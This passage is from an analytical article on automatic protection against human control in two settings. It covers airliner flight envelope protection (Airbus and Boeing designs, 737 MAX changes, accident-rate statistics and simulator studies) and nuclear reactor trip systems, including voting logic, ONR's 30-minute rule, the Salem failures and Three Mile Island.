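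Being able to silence a false stall warning would have spared the Ethiopian crew five minutes of stick shaker. But it also lets pilots silence a true warning, like the one the crew of Air France 447 did not act on. The better angle-of-attack data should reduce this risk by making false warnings rarer and easier to identify.

The deadlines depend on the largest model, the MAX 10. CAPA's *FAA to review Boeing's proposed 737 MAX 10 enhanced flight crew alerting* reports that Congress planned to lift an earlier deadline for changing the MAX 10's alerts and instead require retrofits across the family at Boeing's expense. The smallest model, the MAX 7, received approval on 3 August 2026 with updates to its flight control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

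The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of a 2020 law that demands more thorough safety assessments and human factors evaluations. From October 2027, every newly built MAX needs both changes to receive an airworthiness certificate. Airlines have until October 2029 to add them to the aircraft they already fly.

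## What accident rates say about envelope protection

Investigators write reports about flights on which envelope protection failed or acted wrongly. When it works, the aircraft normally lands safely and nobody investigates, so a list of accidents makes the protection look worse than it is. Comparing the crash rates of protected and unprotected aircraft across whole fleets partly corrects for this.

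### Airbus's comparison of generations

The figures most favourable to envelope protection come from Airbus, which is an interested party. Its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations and calculates a ten-year average accident rate for each. The table omits the earliest jets and gives the rates for fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight.

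| Generation | Main advance | Examples | Fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, early 747s, DC-10, A300 | 0.34 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | Most Boeing 737s (including the MAX), 757, 767, MD-80 | 0.06 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | A320, A330, A350, Boeing 777 and 787, Embraer E-Jets | 0.00 |

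Generation 4 had no such accidents from 2016 to 2025. Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 crashed before 2016, and the figures exclude test and acceptance flights such as XL Airways 888T. Over the whole record, Airbus puts generation 4's rate of such accidents 91% below generation 3's. Generation 4 has made more than 293 million flights.

Generation 4's lack of fatal loss-of-control accidents over the decade is unlikely to be luck. Generation 4 made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so 100 million is a cautious estimate for the decade. At generation 3's rate, that many flights would produce about six such accidents, and the chance of none would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. Generation 4's true rate could still be as high as 0.03 per million flights, half of generation 3's.

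### What else changed

The gap does not isolate the effect of hard limits, because generation 4 includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025, so the zero mostly reflects aircraft with hard limits. The soft-limit aircraft have flown too little to show whether they are equally safe.

Some of the gap probably has causes other than hard or soft limits. The rate fell by 82% between generations 2 and 3, before fly-by-wire protection existed. The figure for generation 2 also comes from an earlier period, because Airbus ends a generation's series once that generation makes fewer than a million flights a year. Pilot training, engines, weather forecasting and airline supervision all improved over the same decades.

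Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, offer a rough way to separate the effect of envelope protection from that of other improvements. Protection does little to prevent them, yet Airbus reports that generation 4's fatal rate is 60% below generation 3's. Airbus credits newer technology, but its own system for preventing overruns is on only 18% of the world's fleet. If losses of control had also fallen by 60% without protection, generation 4 would have had 40 for every 100 in generation 3. It had 9, a further reduction of about 78% that could be due to protection. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of accident would have declined equally, but the calculation suggests that the benefit of protection could be large even after a generous allowance for other improvements.

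The result also depends on which accidents count as loss of control. Airbus excludes those due mainly to a system failure. If false sensor data led an A320's computers to fly it into the ground, the crash could be excluded and the loss-of-control rate could stay at zero. No Airbus airliner has crashed that way, although Lufthansa 1829 came close.

The two 737 MAX crashes show how uncertain the boundary between system failure and loss of control is. MCAS acted on false data in both, but they fall into different categories. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which uses categories assigned by an industry safety team, lists Ethiopian 302 as a system failure. Among Asia-Pacific airlines, it lists two fatal losses of control in the decade and no fatal system failures, so Lion Air 610 must be one of the losses of control.

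The same summary's Middle East totals seem to count a 777 accident as a loss of control. In 2016 an Emirates 777 sank back onto the runway at Dubai during an attempted go-around, and a firefighter died. Airbus reports no loss-of-control accidents in generation 4 for the decade that includes this crash. The 777 lacked thrust, so a limit on bank or angle of attack would not have helped.

If envelope protection explained the whole gap, it would have prevented about 1.3 fatal accidents in 2025 (0.06 per million flights times 21 million flights). That is a large benefit, but the number is small enough that reclassifying a few accidents could change the estimate noticeably.

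### The A320 against the 737

Boeing also has a stake in these comparisons, but its summary gives figures for individual aircraft types. The rates below count only aircraft destroyed in fatal accidents, from any cause, over each type's whole service life.

| Aircraft | Envelope protection | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | Warnings only | 21 | 0.27 |
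| A320 family before the neo | Hard limits | 14 | 0.07 |
| 737-600 to -900 | Warnings only | 11 | 0.08 |
| A320neo family | Hard limits | 1 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | Warnings and MCAS | 2 | 0.27 |

Whether the A320 appears safer than the 737 depends largely on which 737s it is compared with. Its fatal accident rate is about a quarter of that of the 737-300 and its relatives, which entered service a few years before it, but almost the same as that of the 737-600 to -900, which entered service about a decade after it. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the A320, which also flew in earlier, more dangerous years, but it shows that an airliner without hard limits can have a very good record.

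These counts are also too small to detect anything but a large difference. If two types have had *a* and *b* accidents, the 95% margin of error on the ratio of their rates is roughly a factor of

exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

For 14 and 11 accidents, the factor is 2.2, so the A320's true rate could be less than half that of the 737-600 to -900 or more than double it. The true rates would need to differ by a factor of about three for there to be a good chance of detecting a difference.

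The near-equal rates are compatible with Airbus's 91% figure. According to Airbus, loss of control accounted for 32% of the industry's fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025, so preventing 91% of those would reduce the total by only 29%. Detecting a reduction that small with reasonable confidence would take roughly 130 fatal accidents in each family, about ten times as many as either has had.

Long-haul aircraft should offer a better test of hard limits against soft ones, but they have had even fewer fatal accidents. Boeing counts two fatal hull losses for the A330 and two for the 777. If the two types had flown equally often, the margin of error on the ratio of their accident rates would be a factor of about seven, and the formula is crude for such small counts. Air France 447 and Asiana 214 each make up half of their type's total. Boeing counts none for the 787, but it leaves out Air India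 171 because investigators have not determined the cause.

Waiting for more data will not help much, because loss-of-control accidents are rare. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says that the airline trade association IATA counted none worldwide in 2025.

### Kenya Airways 507

Individual accidents can show how a limit might have worked, though they cannot establish a rate. Shortly after midnight on 5 May 2007, a Kenya Airways Boeing 737-800 took off from Douala, Cameroon, with thunderstorms nearby. The captain announced that the autopilot was on, but it had not engaged, probably because someone was pushing on a control column when he pressed the button. *Beyond Redemption* (Lacagnina, 2010) summarises the investigation's account of what followed.

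The aircraft had a slight tendency to roll right, and for nearly a minute neither the pilots nor the autopilot corrected it. FlightGlobal reports that the bank increased from 11 to 34 degrees in about 40 seconds. A spoken warning then alerted the crew. Boeing's simulation showed that a pilot who was not disoriented could easily have levelled the wings at that point, but the captain turned the wheel right, left, further right and left again. He also pushed the right rudder pedal several times. The aircraft rolled to 90 degrees, entered a spiral dive and crashed 23 seconds after the warning, killing all 114 people on board.

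In normal law, an A320 would almost certainly not have drifted into the steep bank, because with the stick centred its computers would have held the bank angle at about 11 degrees. A 777 might have drifted further before its controls pushed back. Either design would have given the crew much longer to notice that the autopilot was off.

It is less certain that protection would have saved the aircraft once the captain began moving the controls. An A320 would have stopped his sidestick commands from rolling it past 67 degrees, but its computers might not have held that limit against a sustained push on the rudder pedal. The crew would also have had little time to recover from 67 degrees of bank at about 2,900 feet.

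The flight accidentally tested something like a soft limit. Four seconds after the warning, the captain pressed the autopilot button again, and this time the autopilot engaged in a basic mode that only tried to reduce the bank from 50 degrees to 30. According to Lacagnina, the captain apparently did not understand the aircraft's reaction and resumed his erratic inputs. A disoriented pilot can overpower a correction that would have saved him, which favours a hard limit. However, this mode was not designed to let the pilot feel through the controls what it was doing, so a 777's steadily increasing resistance might have worked better.

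### Where a counterfactual begins

Envelope protection would probably have prevented the upset of Kenya Airways 507 if it had acted from take-off, but it is doubtful whether it would have prevented the crash if it had acted only after the warning.

The China Airlines dive of 1985, which is cited against hard limits, has the same problem. *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* (Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues, 2016) says that the recovery would have been impossible with hard limits. That claim is too strong. Even if the limits had appeared only during the dive, the crew might still have had enough height for a 2.5 g recovery. Limits that worked from the start would probably have prevented the dive.

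Analysts who ask whether envelope protection would have prevented an accident can also assume too much about the pilot, because a disoriented crew can crash an aircraft without exceeding any limit. In August 2000, a Gulf Air A320 flew into the sea off Bahrain at night after its captain pushed the nose down during a go-around, killing all 143 people on board. If the captain of Kenya Airways 507 had been just as disoriented in an A320, the bank limit might have prevented the spiral dive, but the aircraft might still have crashed.

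### Simulator studies of force feedback

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can change the protection while keeping the aircraft and the emergency the same, which was not possible in the terrain-escape flights in the A330 and 777. At Delft University of Technology, researchers fitted a simulated A320 with a motorised sidestick that grew stiffer near a limit. They tested it with the normal hard limit on angle of attack and with that limit removed, as in alternate law. Without the hard limit, the stiffer stick acted as a soft limit.

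Ellerbroek and colleagues had seven A330 pilots fly through wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed, and make an approach with ice building up on the wings. In the wind shear, pilots with force feedback kept closer to the intended angle of attack, and the feedback helped most without the hard limit. Near the limit, they pulled the stick further back than pilots without the feedback, even though the feedback made it stiffer, apparently because they could feel how much margin remained. The feedback made no clear difference during the icing approach.

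The study's significance tests look much stronger than its evidence. One test statistic in the icing results exceeds 8,000, which is possible only if the analysis treated thousands of moments from seven pilots' flights as if they were independent observations.

In a later trial, eleven Airbus pilots liked the system, but it made no significant difference to height lost, safety margins or workload. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) suggests this may be because the pilots were few, differed from one another and habitually stayed away from the limits.

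The clearest results came from 36 private pilots in three groups. One group had no feedback, another felt vibrations that indicated which way to move the stick, and the third had a stick that stiffened and moved towards the correct position. Each pilot flew a demanding path through wind shear four times with the group's assigned feedback, then four times without any. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (2021), by the same team, explains that they capped the force so that the pilot could always overpower it.

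| Feedback | Average height lost on the first run |
|---|---|
| None | 394 metres |
| Vibrations | 400 metres |
| Force guidance | 316 metres |

The force-guidance group also exceeded the angle-of-attack limit less on its first run. It clearly did better than the vibration group, but its advantage over the group without feedback was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). With practice, pilots without feedback reached a similar level of safety.

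Pilots who had used the force guidance performed worse as soon as the researchers switched it off. Van Baelen and colleagues therefore recommend providing it all the time or not at all, but no aircraft system is certain to work all the time. The result suggests that pilots can come to depend on soft limits as well as hard ones, though the evidence comes from private pilots learning a new task over a few runs.

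The participants knew that emergencies were likely, and the simulated limits were correct. The experiments therefore give some idea of how resistance helps a pilot who should stay within a limit, but they did not test how often it would stop a pilot with good reason to exceed one.

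## Reactor trips: operators may start protection but not stop it

Nuclear regulators favour a rule that lets operators start a shutdown, or trip, at any time but not stop one that has begun. Operators rarely have a good reason to stop a trip, because it takes the plant most of the way to its safe state. A similar rule would make little sense in a cockpit, because pilots sometimes have a good reason to exceed a limit. Much of the dispute between Airbus and Boeing is about how often they do.

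### From the sensor to the control rods

A pressurised water reactor has steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot water from the core boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If the water level in a steam generator falls too far, the core loses part of its cooling. In a typical design with four sensors, the trip then happens in these steps:

1. Each sensor measures the level and sends its reading through its own wiring and electronics. A sensor and its electronics make up one channel.
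2. Each channel compares its reading with a set value, and signals for a trip if the level is too low.
3. If at least two channels signal for a trip, the voting logic cuts the voltage to a small device on each of two large circuit breakers.
4. Without that voltage, a latch releases in each breaker and the breaker opens.
5. The current that holds the control rods above the core has to pass through both breakers. If either one opens, the rods fall into the core under their own weight.

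NRC describes a chain of this kind, with sensors, relays and two breakers in series, at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The rods fall in seconds, and nobody in the control room has to act. A cut wire or a loss of power to the breakers also releases the rods, so many faults shut the reactor down. But ONR cautions that designers can rarely make every failure safe, and usually have to settle for making the most likely ones safe. A latch that jams shut is dangerous because the breaker stays closed when the voltage disappears.

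Even if the water level recovers, the rods stay down until people reset the system and close the breakers. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which British inspectors use to judge a plant's safety, protective actions should not reset themselves.

### Voting among four channels

Suppose that each channel misses 1 in 100 real dangers and that the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-four vote then fails to trip the reactor only if at least three channels fail together. There are four ways for exactly three to fail and one way for all four to fail, so with *q* = 0.01,

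P(no trip) = 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

or about 4 in a million.

Two false signals are enough to cause a spurious trip, and four channels form six possible pairs. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false signal,

P(spurious trip) = 6*q*²(1 − *q*)² + 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴ ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. This vote is therefore about 150 times more likely to trip the reactor needlessly than to miss a real danger, whereas a two-out-of-three vote makes both errors equally often.

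A fourth channel also lets staff repair or test one channel while the reactor is running. The table uses the same 1% figures.

| Arrangement | Fails to trip | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of four channels | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| One channel removed, any two of the other three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| One channel set permanently to "trip", any one of the other three | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 |
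| Two channels removed, both of the others | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With two channels removed, one more failure blocks the trip. ONR advises against ever removing so many channels that all the remaining ones must agree for a trip.

### Failures that the channels share

The figure of 4 in a million depends on the channels failing independently, and they often don't. A technician may calibrate all four wrongly, or all four may contain the same faulty part. If 5% of channel failures come from a cause that disables all four at once, the chance of a shared failure is

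0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 5 in 10,000. This is more than 100 times the figure for independent failures. Adding a fifth channel, with any two still enough to cause a trip, would reduce the independent figure to about 5 in 100 million but leave the shared one unchanged. Shared false signals matter less. If 5% of those also affected all four channels, the chance of a spurious trip would only rise from 6 to about 11 in 10,000.

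The 5% is an illustration, but regulators accept the reasoning behind it. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) states that shared failures limit a system's reliability, however many duplicate parts it has. ONR advises inspectors not to count on a system of similar parts failing less often than 1 time in 10,000 or, in exceptional cases, 1 in 100,000. A designer who calculated a 4 in a million chance of failure for four identical channels could not claim that figure.

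Designers can do better by adding a different kind of equipment. If a second shutdown system failed 1 time in 100 and shared no weaknesses with the first, both would fail together about 5 times in a million. ONR also expects the most important protection systems to detect a fault in more than one way, preferably by measuring different quantities. For example, a loss of cooling that lowers the water level in a steam generator will usually also raise the temperature and pressure of the reactor's own water. On Lufthansa flight 1829, by contrast, all three sensors in the vote measured the same quantity.

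Testing also matters, because a jammed part may go unnoticed until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. Suppose a channel jams once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year. Each jam lasts six months on average before they find it, so the channel is out of action 1% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to below 0.1%.

ONR points out that testing channels at different times finds shared failures sooner. If staff test one of the four every three months, a fault in all of them lasts about six weeks on average instead of six months. In the example, the chance of a shared failure falls from 5 in 10,000 to just over 1 in 10,000. This works only if staff who find one jammed channel then check the others.

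### The 30-minute rule

When a fault could become dangerous within about 30 minutes, ONR expects safety systems to start and work automatically, so that the plant's safety does not depend on operators' actions during that time. Engineers call this the 30-minute rule.

The half-hour rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. It is meant to make designers provide automatic systems that are large enough to cope alone during that time. The half hour does not come from measurements of how quickly operators respond, which ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains would apply only to a particular event at a particular plant.

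This can mean a bigger water tank. Suppose a reactor was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat before it tripped, and its decay heat averages 2% of that over the next half hour. The total is 36 gigajoules, enough to heat and boil away about 14 tonnes of water. If the plant cools the reactor by boiling water, it needs at least that much available without anyone opening a valve.

The half hour is also a minimum. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault, analysts expect the operators to understand the problem 12 minutes later, and the necessary action takes 5 minutes. The operators would probably finish by minute 18. But in the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, the analysts cannot assume that the operators will begin the action before minute 31, so the automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until minute 36. If the analysts expected the operators to need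 40 minutes to understand the problem, the systems would have to keep it safe until minute 46.

Boeing assumed nearly the opposite in its safety assessment of MCAS, that pilots would recognise the false command and correct it immediately. Pilots could hardly follow a 30-minute rule, because they have to keep flying the aircraft and a fault can destroy it in much less time. But the reasoning behind the rule applies to aircraft too. The crews of the two 737 MAXs that crashed had to diagnose the fault in the first minutes, when they were most likely to get it wrong.

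ONR allows exceptions. A crane driver who sees a load start to slip can be expected to stop the crane much sooner, because the driver is already paying attention and the right action is always the same. Older plants may rely on earlier operator action if their owners can show that automation is not reasonably practicable and that people can do the task in time. The rule does not cover severe accidents beyond those the plant's safety systems are designed to handle.

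The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses the half-hour period, and expects operators to practise any earlier action regularly in a full simulator. The IAEA suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, but only as examples. US regulations require automatic protection but set no general half-hour period. They also incorporate IEEE 603, an engineering standard that requires a protective action to continue to completion once it starts.

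### What counts as a "correct" action

Operators may act during the first half hour. ONR says they should be able to start a safety system before the automation does, and to restore one that has failed. They may also act early for commercial reasons, as long as they do not interfere with a system that is working properly. But under ONR's principles, staff should be unable to "negate a correct safety system action".

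ONR ties the word "correct" in this rule to the protection signal. While a signal still requires a safety system and the system is responding to it, operators should not be able to switch the system off or weaken it. If "correct" meant "necessary", somebody would have to judge whether the action was necessary, and an operator who wanted to stop a trip would already have decided that it wasn't.

By this definition, a trip caused by two false readings is also correct for as long as the false readings last. Operators who know the sensors are wrong still have to let the reactor shut down, which normally means a few days of lost production. The pilots of Lufthansa 1829 were in a similar position, but the action they could not switch off was pushing their aircraft towards the ground.

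Needless action by other safety systems can do more harm than a needless trip, so the rules for them are less absolute. ONR accepts that operators may need to override a system that cools the core or contains radioactive material, but only when there is no other way to avoid something worse. WENRA adds that a protection system must not prevent operators from taking "correct actions" in an accident. The rules therefore protect correct actions by both the automation and the operators, but if the two conflict over cooling, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979, neither rule provides a way to tell which is right.

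### The 2026 draft principles

ONR is rewriting its principles. It held a consultation from 27 July to 18 September and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year (ONR, 2026). It had not done so by early December, so the 2014 principles still apply.

The draft repeats, in almost the same words, the rule that staff can start safety functions but cannot negate a correct safety action. It also keeps automatic protection against fast faults. The changes are in the surrounding principles.

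| Subject | 2014 principles | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the half hour begins | When the safety system starts | When the fault occurs |
| Relying on operators sooner | No exception in the text | Acceptable if "appropriately justified" |
| Taking safety functions out of service | Avoid, and never more than one duplicate part at a time | Control, with the number and duration justified for each plant |
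| Spurious actions | Avoid, for example by majority voting | Minimise, with no mention of voting |

The new starting point could give operators slightly less time. Under ONR's current guidance, the 30 minutes start when operators learn that the plant needs protection. The draft counts from the initiating event, so if an alarm sounded four minutes after a fault, they would have 26 minutes. WENRA already counts from the initiating event, so the change would bring Britain closer to the rest of Europe.

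ONR's guidance already allows older plants to justify exceptions, so the draft's exception for justified cases changes little for them. But the 2014 version treats the half hour as a strong expectation for new designs, and the draft wording would make it easier for a new design to depart from it. ONR says it wants shorter, more flexible principles that leave room for innovation. How much the change weakens the rule will depend on which justifications inspectors accept.

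### Salem: the signal came and the breakers stayed shut

Shortly after midnight on 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant was at 12% power and increasing power after a refuelling outage. The water level in one steam generator fell too low, and the protection system correctly signalled for a trip. Both breakers should have opened, but neither did. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* reports that the operators tripped the reactor manually 25 seconds later. This time the breakers opened and the reactor shut down.

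The delay did little harm because the reactor was at 12% power and produced only as much heat in those 25 seconds as it would have in 3 seconds at full power. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the same failure at full power could have caused a very serious accident.

Investigators found that the same failure had happened three days earlier. On 22 February, with the reactor at 20% power, the breakers had not responded to an automatic trip signal, but operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, which hid the failure. The control room indications and computer records showed what had happened, but the staff did not realise it and restarted the plant. The NRC later fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to that time.

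ONR now expects a plant to show its operators directly that a safety system has received a demand and has responded fully. At Salem, everyone was looking for the reactor to shut down, and it did. The information that the breakers had opened three seconds late was available, but someone had to notice it.

NRC traced both failures to jammed latches in the devices that open the breakers when voltage is lost. NRC's *Issue 75* attributed the jamming to excessive wear from improper maintenance. A similar device had already jammed in a breaker at Salem during a routine test in August 1982. NRC reports that workers replaced its coil and put the breaker back into service.

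The fault was in the last part of the chain, so the number of sensors and the voting rule made no difference. If each breaker had jammed independently on 1 demand in 100, both would have jammed together on 1 in 10,000, and the chance of two such failures in a row would have been 1 in 100 million. But both breakers had the same worn mechanism, and nobody repaired it after the first failure, so the second was almost to be expected.

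The manual trip worked because it also sent current to a second coil that forced the breaker open, whereas the automatic signal only removed the voltage that held the latch. The operators deserve credit for acting within half a minute, but their control might have failed too if it had relied on the same jammed latch.

This had nearly happened at Browns Ferry in Alabama in June 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes how operators pressed the two buttons for a manual trip, and 76 of the reactor's 185 control rods stopped before they were fully in. In this type of reactor, water pressure pushes the rods up from below, and water that should have drained from the system blocked them. The automatic system used the same pipes, so neither the operators nor the automation had a separate way to insert the rods.

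### The rule that followed

Engineers call this kind of event an "anticipated transient without scram", meaning a disturbance they expect occasionally, followed by a failure to shut down the reactor. They had argued about the danger for more than a decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that estimates in the 1970s ranged from one failure per 1,000 reactor-years to far fewer than one per million.

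US power reactors had run for fewer than about 1,000 reactor-years in total by 1983. If the most optimistic estimates had been right, the chance of even one such failure by then would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Salem therefore made those estimates very hard to believe, even if its two failures count as one because they shared a cause.

In July 1983, Minogue (1983), head of the NRC's research office, recommended in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* that the agency require better shutdown systems or equipment to limit the harm if a reactor failed to shut down. The rule the NRC adopted in 1984 required every pressurised water reactor to have separate equipment that shuts down the turbine and starts an emergency supply of water to the steam generators, even if the trip system fails. Reactors from two of the three US manufacturers also had to have a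 second, different way of inserting the rods. The rule did not require this of reactors built by Westinghouse, including Salem's.

An NRC task force had proposed a second shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors too. At a meeting the NRC recorded, an adviser, W. Kerr, asked how this would solve a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. Kerr had a point, because a badly run plant can neglect two systems as easily as one, but two different systems are less likely to fail at the same time even if staff neglect both. The NRC also had Westinghouse plants connect the automatic signal to the second coil in each breaker, which was a cheaper way to remove the weakness that Salem had exposed.

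### Why starting and stopping are different

Salem is good evidence for letting people start a protective action, but it gives no support for letting them stop one. The difference is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that the automatic system fails to trip the reactor in 5 out of 10,000 real emergencies, and that operators notice and trip it by hand in nine out of ten of those cases. The chance that nobody trips the reactor falls to

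0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. The benefit would be smaller if the manual control shared parts with the automatic system, as at Browns Ferry.

Now suppose the operators can also cancel a trip, and they wrongly cancel 1 in 1,000 of the trips the plant needs. This adds about 0.001 to the chance of failure, making it roughly 20 times what it was. The reactor would then be less safe than if the operators had no control over the trip. Even very good operators could do more harm than good with a stop button, because they could misuse it in every emergency, whereas the start button is needed only in the few that the automation misses.

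Operators can also start a trip needlessly, but the consequences are the same as those of any other spurious trip.

### The cost of needless trips

The average US reactor tripped several times a year in the early 1980s and now trips less than once a year. Only some of these trips are spurious. The main cost of a spurious trip is lost production. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity loses $1.2 million in sales each day, or $3 million if it takes two and a half days to restart.

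The test for disagreements shows why this is usually worth paying. Suppose that *M*, the cost when the automation prevails and is wrong, is $3 million. Suppose also that a major accident would cost $30 billion and that 1 in 100 wrongly blocked trips would lead to one. Then *H*, the cost when the operators prevail and are wrong, averages $300 million, and the automation should prevail if it is right in more than about 1% of disagreements. In the earlier example of an aircraft's load limit, it had to be right in more than 99.8%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the case for the trip would remain strong even if the reactor numbers changed a lot.

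Trips also strain the plant by quickly changing the temperature of thick metal parts. Westinghouse commonly designed its reactors for about 400 trips from full power over 40 years, or ten a year. At current rates, most plants should use only a small part of that allowance, so wear is a weaker objection to spurious trips than it was in the 1980s.

A spurious trip can also be a sign of a more dangerous fault. If a computer that runs several safety functions trips the reactor because of an internal error, the same error may have disabled the other functions. ONR therefore expects designers of complex protection systems to assume that the other functions have been disabled, and to show that the plant would still be safe.

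ONR warns that frequent trips may also make operators feel pushed to restart a plant before anyone has fully resolved the fault in its safety system. An operator who cannot stop a trip can still restart the reactor too soon afterwards, as happened at Salem between 22 and 25 February.

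## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima: people and automatic protection at odds

The fuel still produces decay heat after a trip, so other equipment has to keep water on it for days. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the reactor tripped within seconds. The emergency cooling also started automatically, but the operators turned most of it off.

### Three Mile Island: a stuck valve and a closed tap

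At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The water in the reactor heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

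| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Reactor trips |
| 13 seconds | Relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | Operator stops one injection pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor system begins to boil |
| 74 to 101 minutes | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam as well as water |
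| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

By the time the leak ended, the top of the core was above the water, and part of the fuel melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. Little radiation escaped. The commission cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles.

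The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. The flow rates support this. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. Full injection could have supplied three times that much water, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of what was lost.

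### Why the water level misled the operators

The operators judged how much water the reactor had by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. Normally the tank has a cushion of steam at the top and the rest of the system is full of water. Then

water in the pressurizer = water in the whole system + steam outside the pressurizer − volume of everything outside it.

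When there is no steam outside the pressurizer, the water level inside it rises and falls with the total amount of water in the system. If water boils elsewhere, the level no longer depends only on that total, because at about 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) steam takes up some twenty times as much space as the water it came from. For example, if 2,000 gallons leak out and another 150 boil into 3,000 gallons of steam, the pressurizer level rises by the equivalent of 850 gallons even though the system has lost water.

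At first the level rose because the pumps were adding water and the water was expanding as it warmed. The operators cut the injection. About a minute later, boiling began and pushed the level even higher, so they drained more water.

Their training had taught them to fear a "solid" system, one so full of water that the pressurizer has no steam cushion. The NRC had warned in the 1970s that pressure can rise very quickly in this state. Because water hardly compresses, warming a rigid, completely full system by 1°C at operating temperature would raise the pressure by more than ten atmospheres. This danger was still much smaller than the danger of uncovering the core.

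Other readings pointed to a leak. The pressure was falling, the pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, and water was collecting in the reactor building's basement. But more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the control panel showed pressure and temperature but not that the combination meant the water was boiling. The commission agreed that operator error had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but did not consider it the fundamental cause. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, published by Atomic Insights, a shift supervisor involved in a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 defends the crew's decision to cut the injection.

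Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged the company to tell operators not to stop injection until either the low-pressure pumps had taken over or the system had returned to normal pressure and temperature. The company never sent out the instruction. The Three Mile Island crew cut the flow when neither condition held, which the instruction would have prohibited.

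The commission also described a more general assumption behind the design, that the operator was "a force for good", as Roger Mattson of the NRC put it in testimony. A safety analysis that left operators out therefore seemed cautious. But it is not cautious if operators can undo what the automation does as well as add to it, especially in the first half hour. The assumption behind the 30-minute rule is that they are most likely to misread a fault during that time.

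### Conditions for stopping injection

Two weeks after the accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) told operators of Westinghouse reactors not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe. If low pressure had started the high-pressure injection, it had to stay on until one of two conditions held:

- both low-pressure injection pumps had been running steadily for at least 20 minutes; or
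- the high-pressure system had run for 20 minutes, and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point.

If that 50°F margin later disappeared, the operators had to start injection again. Plants with other makers' reactors received similar orders.

The margin measures how far the water is below its boiling point, which the pressurizer level could not show. At 2,200 psi, water at 580°F is about 70°F below boiling, but it boils if the pressure falls to about 1,325 psi. At Three Mile Island, boiling began about a minute after the operators cut the flow, so the system could not have met the test.

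The bulletin also addressed an automatic system designed around the same mistaken assumption the operators had made. In some Westinghouse plants, injection started only if the pressurizer had both low pressure and a low water level. With a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level could stay high and the pumps might never start. The NRC told the plants' owners to make low pressure alone start injection.

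Some of the new instructions soon changed. In April the NRC told plants to keep some of the main coolant pumps running after injection started, because turning them off had helped uncover the core at Three Mile Island. Manufacturers then calculated that, with certain small leaks, running the pumps would drain more water and make things worse if they stopped later, so the NRC told operators to turn off all the pumps immediately. By October, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979), regulators and manufacturers thought "immediately" was too strict and agreed that the rule for stopping injection didn't need a fixed 20-minute minimum.

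If engineers had built the April instruction about the pumps into the automation as a hard limit, operators could not have turned the pumps off during those small leaks. The written instruction was much easier to reverse than a hard limit would have been.

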